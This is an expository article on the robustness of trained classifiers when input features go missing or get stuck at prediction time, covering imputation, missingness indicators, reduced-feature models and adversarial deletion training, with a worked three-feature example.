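# Robustness of trained classifiers when input features are fixed or missing at prediction time

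## What it means to fix or remove an input at prediction time

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as e-mails into spam and legitimate mail. Developers fit it to labelled examples, called training data, then freeze its internal settings before using it. Each input consists of features, which are separate pieces of information such as the columns of a table, the pixels of an image or the words of a text. Every feature is usually present during training. In use, some features can go missing or get stuck at one value, and the frozen classifier still has to return an answer. Its robustness to missing or fixed features is how often that answer is still correct.

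Statisticians treat the question as part of missing-data theory, and some machine-learning researchers as a problem of safe design. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a model's outputs depend on, deliberately delete features and measure how much accuracy falls.

### Cases

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, describe a digital camera that feeds a face-recognition system and loses a few pixels to hardware failure over time. A classifier that relied heavily on one of those pixels would perform worse. In their other main example, a spam filter, the word "hurricane" may indicate spam in the training mail but be absent from later spam. Spammers also change their wording in reaction to filters. When they avoid a word, the filter receives a count of zero, as it would for a legitimate message without the word, so the count doesn't show that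 the word was avoided.

*Tureis* (Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari, 2026), a paper on finding faulty sensors in smart homes, separates fail-stop faults, in which the sensor shuts down, from faults in which it keeps sending wrong data. A stuck-at fault is of the second kind. From some moment on, the sensor repeats a constant s in place of the true reading. A simple check would catch a constant outside the sensor's normal range, but a constant inside that range looks like any other reading.

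In hospitals, a feature is often missing because nobody ordered the test. *Preserving Informative Presence* (Sim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) studies a warning score that predicts whether a patient on a general ward will deteriorate within six hours. The score requires age and five vital signs, and uses 13 other measurements when they are available. If a measurement is missing, the software uses the patient's last reading or, if there is none, a standard normal value. *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models* reports that PREDICT v3, a breast-cancer survival calculator, instead gives no estimate when a mandatory input is missing, which affected about a quarter of one dataset.

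Some input features cannot go missing in this sense. *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (2026), which concerns models that classify the nodes of a network, argues that missingness is well defined only for directly observed attributes, whose absence has a clear interpretation. A single coordinate of an embedding (a list of numbers that another model computed, for instance from a text) is not measured by an instrument that could fail.

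### The altered input as a formula

Write $f$ for the trained classifier and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ for an input with $d$ features. A mask $m$ holds a 1 for each deleted feature and a 0 for each intact one. A second vector $r$ holds the replacement values, which the classifier receives in place of the deleted features. The altered input is

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - m) \circ x + m \circ r,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. So $\tilde{x}_j$ equals $x_j$ where $m_j = 0$ and $r_j$ where $m_j = 1$, and the classifier returns $f(\tilde{x})$. Globerson and Roweis use the special case $r = 0$.

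Deletion here means making a feature's true value unavailable to a trained classifier, regardless of what replaces it. Removing a feature and fixing it are therefore the same operation with different choices of the replacement $r$. Most classifiers require a value for each of a set number of inputs, so an experimenter who wants to "remove" a pixel must still choose a number for it. Common choices are zero, the feature's mean in the training data, a random draw, or an estimate computed from the remaining features, called imputation.

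The choice of replacement value can matter even when only a few pixels change. In *Strategies for Robust Image Classification*, Cavey, Dolan and Stock (2020) altered one to five randomly chosen pixels per image, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They set "dead" pixels to 0, "hot" pixels to 1, and "stuck" pixels to a random value. Dead pixels barely changed accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on a black background where most pixels are already 0, while hot and stuck pixels lowered it noticeably. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the three types ranked differently in how much they reduced accuracy.

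### How deletions differ

The problem changes most when developers know in advance which features will be missing. If a hospital knows in March that its lactate analyser will go out of service in June, it can train a new classifier without lactate before then. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost (2007), in *Handling Missing Values when Applying Classification Models*, call this a reduced-feature model. This approach needs a separate model for each missingness pattern, which is the combination of present and absent features in a given input. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ patterns, more than a million for 20 features, so preparing for all of them soon becomes impractical. Robustness research usually studies the harder case of a single classifier whose developers did not know which features would be missing.

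Some deletions affect every input, while others vary between inputs. A dead pixel affects every photograph, and a dropped database column is missing for every customer. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *TabFSBench*, a benchmark for tabular data, write this as $C^{test} \subsetneq C^{train}$, meaning that the test columns are a strict subset of the training columns. In contrast, which blood tests were not ordered varies from patient to patient. In the formula, the first kind of deletion uses one mask $m$ for the whole test set, and the second uses a separate mask $m_i$ for each input $i$. Deletions can also come in blocks. When a seismic station goes down, all the numbers it supplied go missing together, so *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) models missingness station by station.

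Deletion methods also differ in how they choose the features. Random deletion picks them by chance. Worst-case deletion removes whichever permitted set harms the classifier most, where usually any $K$ features are permitted. Globerson and Roweis prefer the worst case because it requires no assumptions about how deletions come about, and they train classifiers against it. Many experiments use methods between these two. Cheng and colleagues also remove columns in order of their correlation with the label, and Saar-Tsechansky and Provost delete features from the top two levels of a decision tree, reasoning that deleting a feature the model hardly uses tests nothing. However, removing features in order of individual importance may not find the worst set. If two columns duplicate each other, removing both may greatly reduce accuracy even if removing either one alone barely changes it.

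Finally, the classifier may receive a flag that something is missing, making its input the pair $(\tilde{x}, m)$, or it may receive $\tilde{x}$ alone. *Comparing conventional and Bayesian workflows for clinical outcome prediction modelling* uses a "Test not taken" category in a model of severe COVID-19. Camera failures can be of either kind. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, catalogue the ways a vehicle camera can fail and record whether each yields no image or an altered one. Dead pixels yield an altered image, which the driving software processes like any other.

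A silent replacement can cause trouble even when part of the system detects it. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) describes a test with readings stuck at the training median plus or minus one standard deviation, values that are individually unremarkable. All 3,150 groups of readings raised an alarm. The system then gave 2,840 of them (90.2%) one of its existing fault labels, all of them wrong because its classifier had no category for stuck sensors. Borhani and colleagues designed their system to turn silent faults into flagged ones. Once it locates a faulty sensor, it masks that sensor from then on, a condition included in its training.

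### Why the value is missing

A mask shows which values are missing but not why. The statistician Donald Rubin introduced the standard classification of reasons in 1976, and *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) extends it to prediction, where the test data can have gaps as well as the training data. Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the pattern of gaps is independent of all the values, seen or unseen, as when a courier drops one blood sample in a hundred. Values are missing at random (MAR) if the pattern depends only on values that remain observed. For example, a ward might order a lactate test whenever the recorded blood pressure is low, and for no other reason. In all other cases, values are missing not at random (MNAR). Typically, a feature's own value causes its absence, as when a thermometer cuts out above 80 degrees.

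The label $Y$ is known in the training data but unknown at prediction time, so Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, split the missing at random (MAR) condition into two cases. Gaps that depend on $Y$ can still count as MAR where $Y$ is observed, but not where it is unobserved. Medical data often have this dependence. Guillen-Ramirez, Sanchez-Taltavull and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of postoperative infections by strategic data imputation and explainable machine learning*, modelled whether blood tests were ordered after surgery, adjusting for what was known before and during the operation, and concluded that the gaps were systematically related to whether the patient had an infection. In Sim and colleagues' data, lactate was missing for over 80% of the patients who stayed stable and about 7% of those who deteriorated.

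A gap of this kind is itself evidence. Catoire and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts severe brain injury from, among other things, whether the patient takes anticoagulants. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to say, so a missing answer makes the injury more likely. This yields two different targets for an ideal prediction,

$$\Pr(Y \mid X_o) \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr(Y \mid X_o, M),$$

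where $X_o$ stands for the observed features and $M$ for the missingness pattern. They coincide only if the pattern adds nothing about $Y$ beyond what the observed values already reveal. Sim and colleagues measured the difference by training two versions of their model, one on vital signs and age and one with an added yes-or-no entry for whether anyone had ordered laboratory tests, without the results. The area under the ROC curve (the chance that a patient who deteriorates gets a higher score than one who does not) rose from 0.831 to 0.849.

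What a missing value indicates can also vary between settings. *Comparing conventional and Bayesian workflows* notes that a doctor may skip a test because the patient is doing well, or because the patient is in palliative care with a poor prognosis. A classifier that learned one of these associations would make errors on a ward where the other was more common.

Most deletion experiments avoid these complications because they delete features at random, so the values are missing completely at random and their absence carries no information about the label. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost assume this for most of their study but warn that it may not hold in practice. Random deletion isolates the effect of losing a value, but its results do not transfer directly to a hospital, where the absence is informative. Worst-case deletion that depends on each input's values and label is the opposite extreme,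 where values are missing not at random (MNAR).

### Measuring the loss

Clean accuracy, $A(0)$, is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right with every feature present, and $A(k)$ is its accuracy after $k$ features are deleted. The deletion curve plots $A(k)$ against the share of features deleted, $k/d$. For random deletion, each point is an average over many masks. Cheng and colleagues, for example, evaluate up to 10,000 different sets of columns per point. *RISE* (2018), a method for explaining image classifiers, uses the same name for a plot of the model's output score for a class as pixels are set to 0 in order of estimated importance. That score can fall a long way before the predicted class changes.

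The absolute loss is $A(0) - A(k)$, in percentage points. Cheng and colleagues report the relative change,

$$\Delta = \frac{A(k) - A(0)}{A(0)},$$

and Saar-Tsechansky and Provost use the same quantity times 100. Relative figures make it easier to compare models that start from different accuracies, but they hide the floor. On a balanced two-class task, a model with 90% clean accuracy that falls to pure guessing has lost 44% of its accuracy. On a balanced ten-class task the same collapse is a loss of 89%. A weak model also has less to lose, so a flat curve may only mean that the model was never much good.

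Neither figure reveals whether the classifier could have done better with what was left. For that one needs the retrained ceiling $R(k)$, the accuracy of a model trained from the start on only the remaining features. The loss then splits in two:

$$A(0) - A(k) = \underbrace{[A(0) - R(k)]}_{\text{information lost}} + \underbrace{[R(k) - A(k)]}_{\text{failure to use what remains}}.$$

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the mean colour, the network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Missing information therefore accounts for about 13 of the 76 points lost, and the other 63 were lost because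 the original network could not use the pixels that remained.

A small artificial dataset from the same paper shows how this can happen. Only four of its 16 columns contain any information about the label, and the columns share strong noise. When the 12 uninformative columns are deleted first, a retrained linear model loses no accuracy, but the original linear model loses accuracy quickly because its weights cancel the shared noise only when all 16 columns are present.

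Retraining gives only an estimate of the ceiling, because the retrained model may draw on redundant features that the original never used. It can also beat the original if the deleted columns were mostly noise, which makes the estimate of "information lost" negative. Hooker and colleagues designed remove-and-retrain to rank explanation methods, but *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that it favours blurry importance maps when used this way. In theory, the best possible predictor gives the ceiling a cleaner definition. *A primer on linear classification with missing data* (2024) shows that, for labels of +1 and −1, this predictor has one rule per missingness pattern, each returning the more likely label given the remaining values and the pattern itself. Researchers can compute it exactly in small examples.

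### A worked example

Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1 with equal chance. Three features, each also +1 or −1, match the label with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, independently given $y$. A linear classifier adds up the features with weights $w$ and returns the sign of the sum, tossing a coin if the sum is zero. This example compares equal weights, (1,1,1), with weights (3,1,1).

With all features intact, equal weights give a majority vote, which is right when at least two features match the label. The probability that all three match is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576, the probability that feature 1 and exactly one other match is 0.9 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.288, and the probability that only features 2 and 3 match is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064. The vote is therefore right 92.8% of the time, the best that any classifier can do with these features. With weights (3,1,1), features 2 and 3 together contribute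 at most 2 against the 3 from feature 1, so the prediction always follows feature 1 and is right 90% of the time.

When feature 1 is set to zero, both classifiers compute $x_2 + x_3$. Features 2 and 3 both match the label with probability 0.64. They disagree with probability 0.32, and the coin flip is then right half the time, so accuracy is 0.64 + 0.16 = 80%. No rule based on these two features alone can do better, so retraining without feature 1 would not raise the accuracy.

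Fixing feature 1 at +1 instead makes the equal-weight sum $1 + x_2 + x_3$, which is negative only if both remaining features are −1. When $y = +1$, the prediction is wrong only if both features mismatch, so accuracy is 1 − 0.04 = 96%. When $y = -1$, both have to match, so accuracy is 64%. The average is still 80%, but most errors now occur when $y = -1$. With weights (3,1,1), the sum is $3 + x_2 + x_3$, which is always at least 1, so the classifier always predicts +1 and its accuracy is 50%.

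The same arithmetic covers the other kinds of deletion:

| Treatment of the input | Weights (1,1,1) | Weights (3,1,1) | Retrained ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features intact | 92.8% | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| Feature 1 set to zero | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Feature 1 fixed at +1 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Feature 2 set to zero | 85.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| One feature, chosen at random, set to zero | 83.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
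| Most harmful feature for each input set to zero | 75.2% | 72.0% | – |

(The last row has no simple ceiling, because the choice of feature depends on the label and a retrained model could learn from the pattern of gaps.)

Which classifier is more robust depends on the row. Under random deletion to zero, (3,1,1) does better because two times in three it loses a feature it was already ignoring, while equal weights do better under worst-case deletion. The 30-point gap in the third row comes entirely from the replacement value, since the same feature is missing in the second row, where the two classifiers tie. Feature 1 is +1 in half of all training inputs and never zero, yet zero is the harmless replacement in this example because it is the feature's mean and doesn't tilt the sum towards either class. An accuracy figure is therefore incomplete without the replacement value used in the test.

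The hospital score shows a milder version of this. Sim and colleagues, several of whom work for the medical-AI company AITRICS, used the same model and patients and changed only how the software filled in missing laboratory results. The area under the ROC curve was 0.918 with standard normal laboratory values, 0.883 with random draws from around the observed mean, and 0.827 with a statistical method that estimates each missing value from the other data. The researchers made the random draws separately for patients who did and did not deteriorate, which should, if anything, have improved the result. They suggest that normal values preserve what the doctors implied by not ordering a test. Another possible explanation is that the model was trained on records filled with normal values and performed badly with any other filling.

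## The view that a lost input is a missing-data problem

Statisticians treat the loss of an input as an ordinary prediction problem with less information. The remaining features $X_o$ are known, and usually so is the pattern of missing features $M$. The best prediction is the label $Y$ with the highest probability $\Pr(Y \mid X_o, M)$. By this standard, a classifier is robust if it is nearly as accurate as the best prediction for every pattern of missing features. Any shortfall comes from the model or from how the missing values were filled in, and better statistical methods should remove it.

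*On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* writes this best predictor, with its one rule per missingness pattern $m$, as a sum:

$$f^{*}(X_o, M) = \sum_{m \in \{0,1\}^d} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_o, M = m]\;\mathbf{1}\{M = m\}.$$

The last factor is 1 for the pattern that occurred and 0 for all others, so each input uses exactly one rule. If the label is coded as 0 or 1, the expectation is the probability that the label is 1.

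Sometimes a single formula contains all the rules. In the earlier worked example, where three features match the label with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, the log-odds of a positive label are

$$\log\frac{\Pr(y=+1 \mid x)}{\Pr(y=-1 \mid x)} = 2.20\,x_1 + 1.39\,x_2 + 1.39\,x_3.$$

When a feature goes missing at random, its term drops out, which is the same as setting the feature to zero. These weights therefore give the best prediction for all eight patterns. On complete inputs they always agree with the equal weights (1,1,1), because features 2 and 3 together outweigh feature 1. But when feature 2 is lost, these weights are right 90% of the time and equal weights only 85%. Two classifiers can thus behave identically on complete data but differ in robustness, so a developer cannot choose between them by their accuracy on complete data alone.

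Real features are rarely independent in this way, and when they are not, the rules for different patterns of missing features do not fit into one short formula. Practitioners approximate them by filling in the missing values, marking which values are missing, or training separate models.

### Filling the gaps

*Models that are Resistant to Missing Values* notes that neural networks and support vector machines cannot accept missing values. Most users therefore impute them. Constant imputation replaces every missing value in a column with the same number, usually the training mean. Conditional imputation estimates each missing value from the features that are present. To do this, the software fits a regression of each feature on all the others in the training data and stores the results. If an input has several missing values, the software first fills them with means, then repeatedly re-estimates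 each one from the other features until the values converge.

Both kinds of filling compute the imputed value from features the classifier already has, or from none, so they add no information about the label. They only put what is known into a form the classifier can use.

A single filled-in value also hides uncertainty. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* gives the example of a feature $X$ spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an outcome equal to $X^2$ plus noise. If $X$ is missing, mean imputation inserts 1/2 and the model predicts 1/4, which is too low because the average of $X^2$ is 1/3. The same mistake can flip a classifier's prediction. Suppose patients are at risk when their potassium, rescaled to spread evenly between 0 and 1, is below 0.3 or above 0.7. Mean imputation gives a patient with no potassium reading a value of 0.5, so the classifier labels the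 patient safe, even though 60% of such patients are at risk.

Averaging over plausible values avoids this. The user draws many candidate values for the missing features from their distribution given the observed ones, runs the classifier on each completed input, and averages the resulting probabilities:

$$\Pr(Y \mid x_o) = \int \Pr(Y \mid x_o, x_m)\, p(x_m \mid x_o)\, dx_m.$$

In the potassium example, the classifier would label about 60 of 100 draws "at risk", and the average would be right. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* proves that this procedure, applied to the best classifier for complete data, also gives the best prediction for incomplete data, provided that whether a value is missing depends only on features that are always observed. This is the most useful of the theorems for a classifier that nobody can retrain, because the procedure leaves the classifier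 unchanged. However, someone must model how the missing features are distributed given the others, which is hard when many features are missing.

Averaging fails when missingness is informative about the outcome. In another example from the same paper, the outcome is on average $X$ when $X$ was recorded and $3X$ when it was not. Filling in plausible values gives a prediction of 1/2 for the unrecorded cases, but the correct prediction is 3/2, which cannot be learned from the recorded cases.

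### Marking the gaps

Missingness indicators pass the mask $m$ to the classifier as extra columns. They double the number of inputs and let even a linear model adjust its score when, for example, lactate was not measured. If the training data had no gaps, these columns held only zeros, so the model could not learn how to respond to a 1.

Decision trees can handle missing values without filling them in. A tree classifies each case by a series of tests, such as "temperature above 38?". With surrogate splits, the training software also stores backup tests on other features, chosen to match the original split as closely as possible, so pulse might stand in for a missing temperature. C4.5, a classic tree-building program, instead sends the case down both branches and weights the two answers by the share of training cases that went each way. Both methods work on a tree built from complete data.

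A third method, "missing incorporated in attribute", has the training algorithm try three options at each test in a decision tree. It sends all cases with a gap to the left, to the right, or into a branch of their own, and keeps whichever option gives the smallest error. XGBoost, a widely used program that adds up many small trees, learns its default branches this way. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* recommends the method because it can exploit informative gaps, though in a small theoretical comparison surrogate splits did better when another feature closely tracked the missing one.

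### A separate model for each pattern

The most direct approach is to estimate each rule in the sum separately, using a reduced-feature model for each pattern of missing features. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost compared these models with imputation, and their study is still the clearest test of the question.

The experiments used classification trees built on complete training data from 15 datasets with 6 to 40 features, then removed important features from the test cases. They compared three ways of handling the missing values: estimating them from the other features, with a second tree for categories and linear regression for numbers; using C4.5's weighted branches; and fitting a reduced model, which uses only the features that remain. Averaged over ten random splits and all datasets, accuracy fell by 3.76% with reduced models, 8.73% with estimated values and 12.98% with C4.5's method, each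 relative to the accuracy with all features known. Reduced models beat estimated values on 14 of the 15 datasets and C4.5's method on 13. On the Downsize dataset, reduced models lost less than 1%, compared with 10.97% and 8.32% for the other two methods.

A reduced model is trained on only the remaining features, so its accuracy is the ceiling for what retraining can recover. In this experiment, the lost information therefore accounts for a drop of roughly 4%. Poor use of the remaining features added about 5 points to the drop under one treatment and 9 under the other.

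The two kinds of imputation failed on different datasets, which Saar-Tsechansky and Provost attribute to how well the remaining features predict the missing one. Suppose features A and B are copies of each other and both determine the label. A tree built on complete data uses only A. When A is missing, C4.5's method has no feature left to use, but estimating A from B restores a perfect prediction. If A and B are unrelated, any estimate of A is a guess at its most common value. In one such example, guessing gave 38% accuracy, while weighting the branches, as C4.5 does, gave 62%. A reduced model does well in both situations because it learns directly how B relates to the label.

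Reduced models also had an advantage with classifiers other than single trees. With ensembles of 30 trees, they beat estimated values on 12 datasets and C4.5's method on 14. With logistic regression, they beat estimated values on all 15, though by only 2.59% on average. The methods ranked the same on four business datasets with naturally occurring gaps, one of them on hospital readmissions, but the differences were smaller, at most 3.4%. These smaller differences are probably the better guide to practice, since the main experiment deliberately removed important features.

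The obstacle is the number of models. In 2007 it took Saar-Tsechansky and Provost over half an hour to fit all 256 for a dataset with only eight features. They tried several ways round this:

- A model can be fitted only when a case with a new pattern arrives, which means keeping the training data and making the user wait.
- Developers can store models for some patterns and impute for the rest. Ranking patterns by their frequency times the expected gain in accuracy worked better than ranking by frequency alone, and even a few stored models helped considerably.
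- One model per feature, each trained without that feature, needs only $d$ models. When several features are missing, the corresponding models average their predictions and handle the other gaps by C4.5's method.

With three features missing, the last scheme improved accuracy by 3.27% over a single tree with imputation, compared with 5.27% for the full set of reduced models and 1.98% for an ordinary ensemble of the same size. Its lead over the ordinary ensemble shrank as more features went missing. When features fail in blocks, the full set needs fewer models, because the $d$ in $2^d$ is then the number of blocks rather than the number of individual features.

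### When a crude filling is enough

These results seem to contradict a series of theorems showing that almost any imputation is good enough. But the theorems concern models fitted to data that already had gaps, whereas Saar-Tsechansky and Provost fed imputed values to trees fitted only to complete records.

In the example with $X^2$, suppose half of the training values of $X$ are missing at random and each is replaced with 0.5. The training set then has many rows at exactly 0.5, and their outcomes average 1/3. A sufficiently flexible algorithm will fit 1/3 at that point and $x^2$ everywhere else. Because a continuous measurement almost never equals exactly 0.5, that value in effect becomes a code for "missing", and the prediction is optimal whether $X$ is observed or missing. If the training data were complete, the algorithm would fit $x^2$ at 0.5 too, and its prediction for a missing value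 would still be 1/4.

*On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* proves this for any constant, given unlimited data, a learning algorithm that can approximate any function, and gaps that depend only on fully observed features. The constant must be the same in training and in use. Filling gaps in the test data with that data's own mean would change the value that marks a gap. The paper also notes that a model trained on complete data learns only the rule for complete inputs, and that gaps appearing later are a shift in the data that needs other methods. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a classifier that wasn't prepared for missing inputs. Developers can prepare one by masking training values at random, though this has its own drawbacks.

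Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, removed most of the remaining conditions. Their result holds for nearly all smooth imputation functions, any number of incomplete features, and any cause of missingness, including when the value itself affects whether it is missing. It also extends to two-class classification. The proof is geometric. With three features, complete inputs fill a three-dimensional space. Inputs with one missing value lie on a surface once filled in, because the filled-in value is a function of the other two. Inputs with two missing values lie on a curve. Two such surfaces normally cross only along a line, so one can tell from almost every filled-in point which features were missing, and a flexible model can apply a different rule on each surface.

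The filled data should therefore still show which values were missing. *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) states this condition exactly for a single incomplete feature, where the prediction is optimal only if the filled value reveals with certainty that the original was missing. Features with few possible values can violate this condition. If a feature is +1 or −1 equally often, and half of its values are missing and filled with +1, then two out of three +1s in the data are filled in, and no algorithm can separate them from the real ones. Filling with 0 or a "missing" category solves this problem.

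The theorems also don't establish how much data the algorithm needs. A linear model does not meet their conditions even when the outcome is a linear function of the complete features, because the best rule after constant filling has up to $2^d$ separate linear pieces. Perfect conditional imputation does not make the task simple either, because Le Morvan and colleagues prove that the best function on perfectly imputed data generally has jumps, which are hard to learn from limited samples.

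In their simulations, with 50 features, half the values missing and 100,000 training examples, the jumps had little effect on accuracy. An ordinary neural network given perfect conditional imputations came close to the best possible accuracy. Among methods available in practice, the best trained the imputation and the prediction together, using NeuMiss, a network layer that approximates the expected missing values for whichever pattern of missing features occurs.

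### How much better imputation helps

If flexible models can compensate for crude imputation, a better imputer should improve predictions little, and experiments find this for models trained with missing values. In *Imputation for prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) deleted 20% or 50% of the values at random from 19 datasets, in both training and test data, and combined four imputers with three prediction models. They measured both imputation and prediction by $R^2$, the share of variation explained. The models predicted numbers, not classes.

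Gains in prediction were typically a tenth or less of the gains in imputation. For XGBoost, the strongest predictor, they averaged about a fortieth. Moving from mean imputation to the best imputer at 50% missing raised imputation $R^2$ by about 0.3, which at that ratio adds about 0.0075 to prediction $R^2$. When the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself, the benefit was even smaller, and without missingness indicators better imputation slightly hurt XGBoost on average.

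Missingness indicators helped even though the gaps were random and carried no information about the outcome. Le Morvan and Varoquaux suggest that an indicator works as a switch, which makes it easier to fit the jumps that the theory predicts. To test this, they shuffled each row's indicators, which kept the number of gaps but not their location. The shuffled indicators harmed the neural networks and made no difference to XGBoost, so the benefit comes from knowing which features are missing.

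A classifier trained on complete data depends more on how missing values are filled in. Friedjungová, Vašata and Jiřina (2019), in *Missing Features Reconstruction and Its Impact on Classification Accuracy*, trained six kinds of classifier on complete data and then removed whole columns from the test set. With good imputation, accuracy fell by less than 1% on a breast-cancer dataset and several artificial ones, even with half the columns removed. On two other datasets, it fell by 1–2% with a tenth of the columns removed and by about 10% with half removed. Linear regression and its iterated variant were usually the best imputers, better than neural networks and boosted trees. The more accurate classifiers lost more accuracy, as one would expect if they used finer detail in the data.

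Two papers from 2026 examine whether an imputer should be trained to improve label prediction rather than to recover the missing value. Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026), in *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, fill the gaps with a conventional method, then train a correction to the filled values together with the classifier to reduce classification errors. On 98 datasets where training and test data had the same kind and amount of gaps, their method was barely better than filling with the column mean, keeping 89.3% of the accuracy on complete data compared with 89.0%.

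The results changed when the amounts differed. The table compares the joint method on 36 datasets with the conventional imputer that turned out to be best in each setting.

| Missing in training | Missing at prediction | Mean difference in accuracy | Share of cases won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | −1.5 points | 25% |
| 10% | 50% | +12.4 points | 74% |
| 10% | 70% | +8.7 points | 67% |
| 30% | 10% | −1.5 points | 26% |
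| 30% | 50% | +14.3 points | 82% |
| 30% | 70% | +10.6 points | 82% |

The size of the mismatch only partly explains the gains, although Salvador and colleagues attribute them to it. The method lost slightly when the share of missing values rose from 10% to 30%, but won clearly when it rose by the same amount from 30% to 50%. It seems to help when at least half the values are missing and training did not prepare the model for that. The kind of mismatch also mattered. The method gained 15 to 18 points when values were missing at prediction time because of the values themselves and the training gaps had another cause, but it lost slightly when the gaps switched to depending on observed features. These margins may overstate what a user would gain, because the method was compared with conventional imputers but not with mean filling plus indicators, which does very well elsewhere.

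The paper also supports the older finding that reconstruction accuracy is a poor guide to prediction accuracy. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 if the rankings were identical, was only 0.16 in one set of experiments and 0.32 in the other.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Imputation-Classification for Supervised Learning with Missing Data*, aim to implement the averaging formula directly by training two networks. The first generates random fillings for the missing values, and the second sorts the completed inputs into the $n$ real classes plus an extra class for "imputed". The first is trained to produce fillings that the second assigns to a real class. Liu and colleagues prove that, when values are missing completely at random, the optimum has fillings with the right distribution and class probabilities that average to the best prediction, though training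 may not reach it. They also report that the second network can learn to detect imputed inputs from irrelevant traces of the filling, and they alternate between two training objectives to prevent this. Their system beat conventional pipelines and recent generative methods on two image collections and on tabular data with naturally missing values, most clearly when many values were missing.

Most of this evidence rests on values deleted completely at random. Fan (2026), in *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation*, calls this assumption strong and often unrealistic. It favors imputation, since random gaps are the easiest to fill. The evidence is less useful for judging missingness indicators, which should help more when the gaps are informative.

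### Losses known in advance

If developers know of a loss in advance, as with the lactate analyser described earlier, they need only one reduced model. Keeping the column in training and filling it in at prediction time has no advantage that offsets its drawbacks. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost argue that at best this adds an irrelevant variable to the fit, and at worst the model relies on the lost feature and learns too little about the features that could replace it.

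The old lactate readings can still be useful during training. Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist introduced this idea in 2009 as learning using privileged information, meaning information available for the training examples but not at prediction time. In a common version, the developer trains a "teacher" model on all the features, then trains a "student" model on the remaining ones to reproduce both the teacher's probabilities and the recorded labels.

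In the three-feature example, suppose feature 1 is about to disappear. Among training cases where features 2 and 3 are both +1, the label is positive 94% of the time. A model trained on labels alone must estimate that figure from +1 and −1 labels. The teacher, which uses feature 1, gives each of these cases a probability of either 0.99 or 0.64. These probabilities average to the same 94% but vary much less than the labels, so the student needs fewer examples to get close to that figure. It still cannot exceed the 80% accuracy that features 2 and 3 allow. Privileged information can therefore help a model reach the retrained ceiling when labelled data are scarce, but it cannot raise that ceiling, and the student will learn a poor teacher's errors.

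### Patients with missing predictors

In clinical use, patients usually arrive one at a time and their outcomes are unknown, which rules out some standard imputation practices. Researchers who estimate effects from a finished dataset are often advised to include the outcome when they impute the other variables, but a doctor making a prediction doesn't have it. Much imputation software also fills in a whole table without keeping a model that could be applied to the next patient. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* points out that imputing new data separately from the training data fails completely if there is only one new case. The imputation model therefore has to be fitted in advance, without the outcome, and deployed with the classifier.

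In 2022, Perez-Lebel and colleagues compared several imputers combined with boosted trees on large health databases. According to Le Morvan and Varoquaux's summary, adding missingness indicators improved predictions significantly, and no method was significantly better than mean imputation with indicators. Perez-Lebel and colleagues recommend trees that handle missing values without imputation, mainly because they need little computation.

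Doctors can also decline to predict, as the breast-cancer calculator PREDICT v3 does, or obtain the missing value. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost list both options, which a camera does not have. Ordering the test makes sense if its expected benefit over the best prediction available without it exceeds its cost. They also advise treating "missing" as a value when the gaps depend on the outcome, but only if the same dependence will hold where the model is used. If a hospital starts ordering lactate for everyone on admission, that dependence disappears even though the patients are no different from before.

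## The view that classifiers should be built for the worst loss

Imputation, missingness indicators and reduced models work best when developers know something about how features will go missing. Developers often can't predict this, for example which of a camera's pixels will fail or which words spammers will avoid next. Globerson and Roweis therefore treat training as a game in which one player chooses the classifier's weights and an opponent, who knows those weights, deletes the features whose removal does the most harm. They assume only that at most $K$ features disappear from any one input and that each becomes zero. A classifier that withstands this opponent also withstands the random failure of up to $K$ features.

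### Training against an opponent

Their algorithm, FDROP, modifies the linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that looks for weights $w$ which put the training examples on the correct side of a boundary with room to spare. With labels $y$ of +1 or −1, the margin of an example is

$$y\,w\cdot x = \sum_j y\,w_j x_j,$$

which is positive when the prediction is right. Training penalises small margins through the hinge loss $[1 - y\,w\cdot x]_+$, where $[a]_+$ equals $a$ if $a$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss is zero once the margin reaches 1, and at least 1 for every misclassified example, so the total is never smaller than the number of training errors.

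Feature $j$ contributes $y\,w_j x_j$ to the margin, and setting it to zero removes exactly that amount. The opponent therefore only has to sort the contributions and delete the $K$ largest. Writing $s_i$ for the sum of the $K$ largest contributions in example $i$, FDROP minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \big[\,1 - y_i\,w\cdot x_i + s_i\,\big]_+ .$$

The first term keeps the weights small, and the constant $C$ sets the balance between the two terms.

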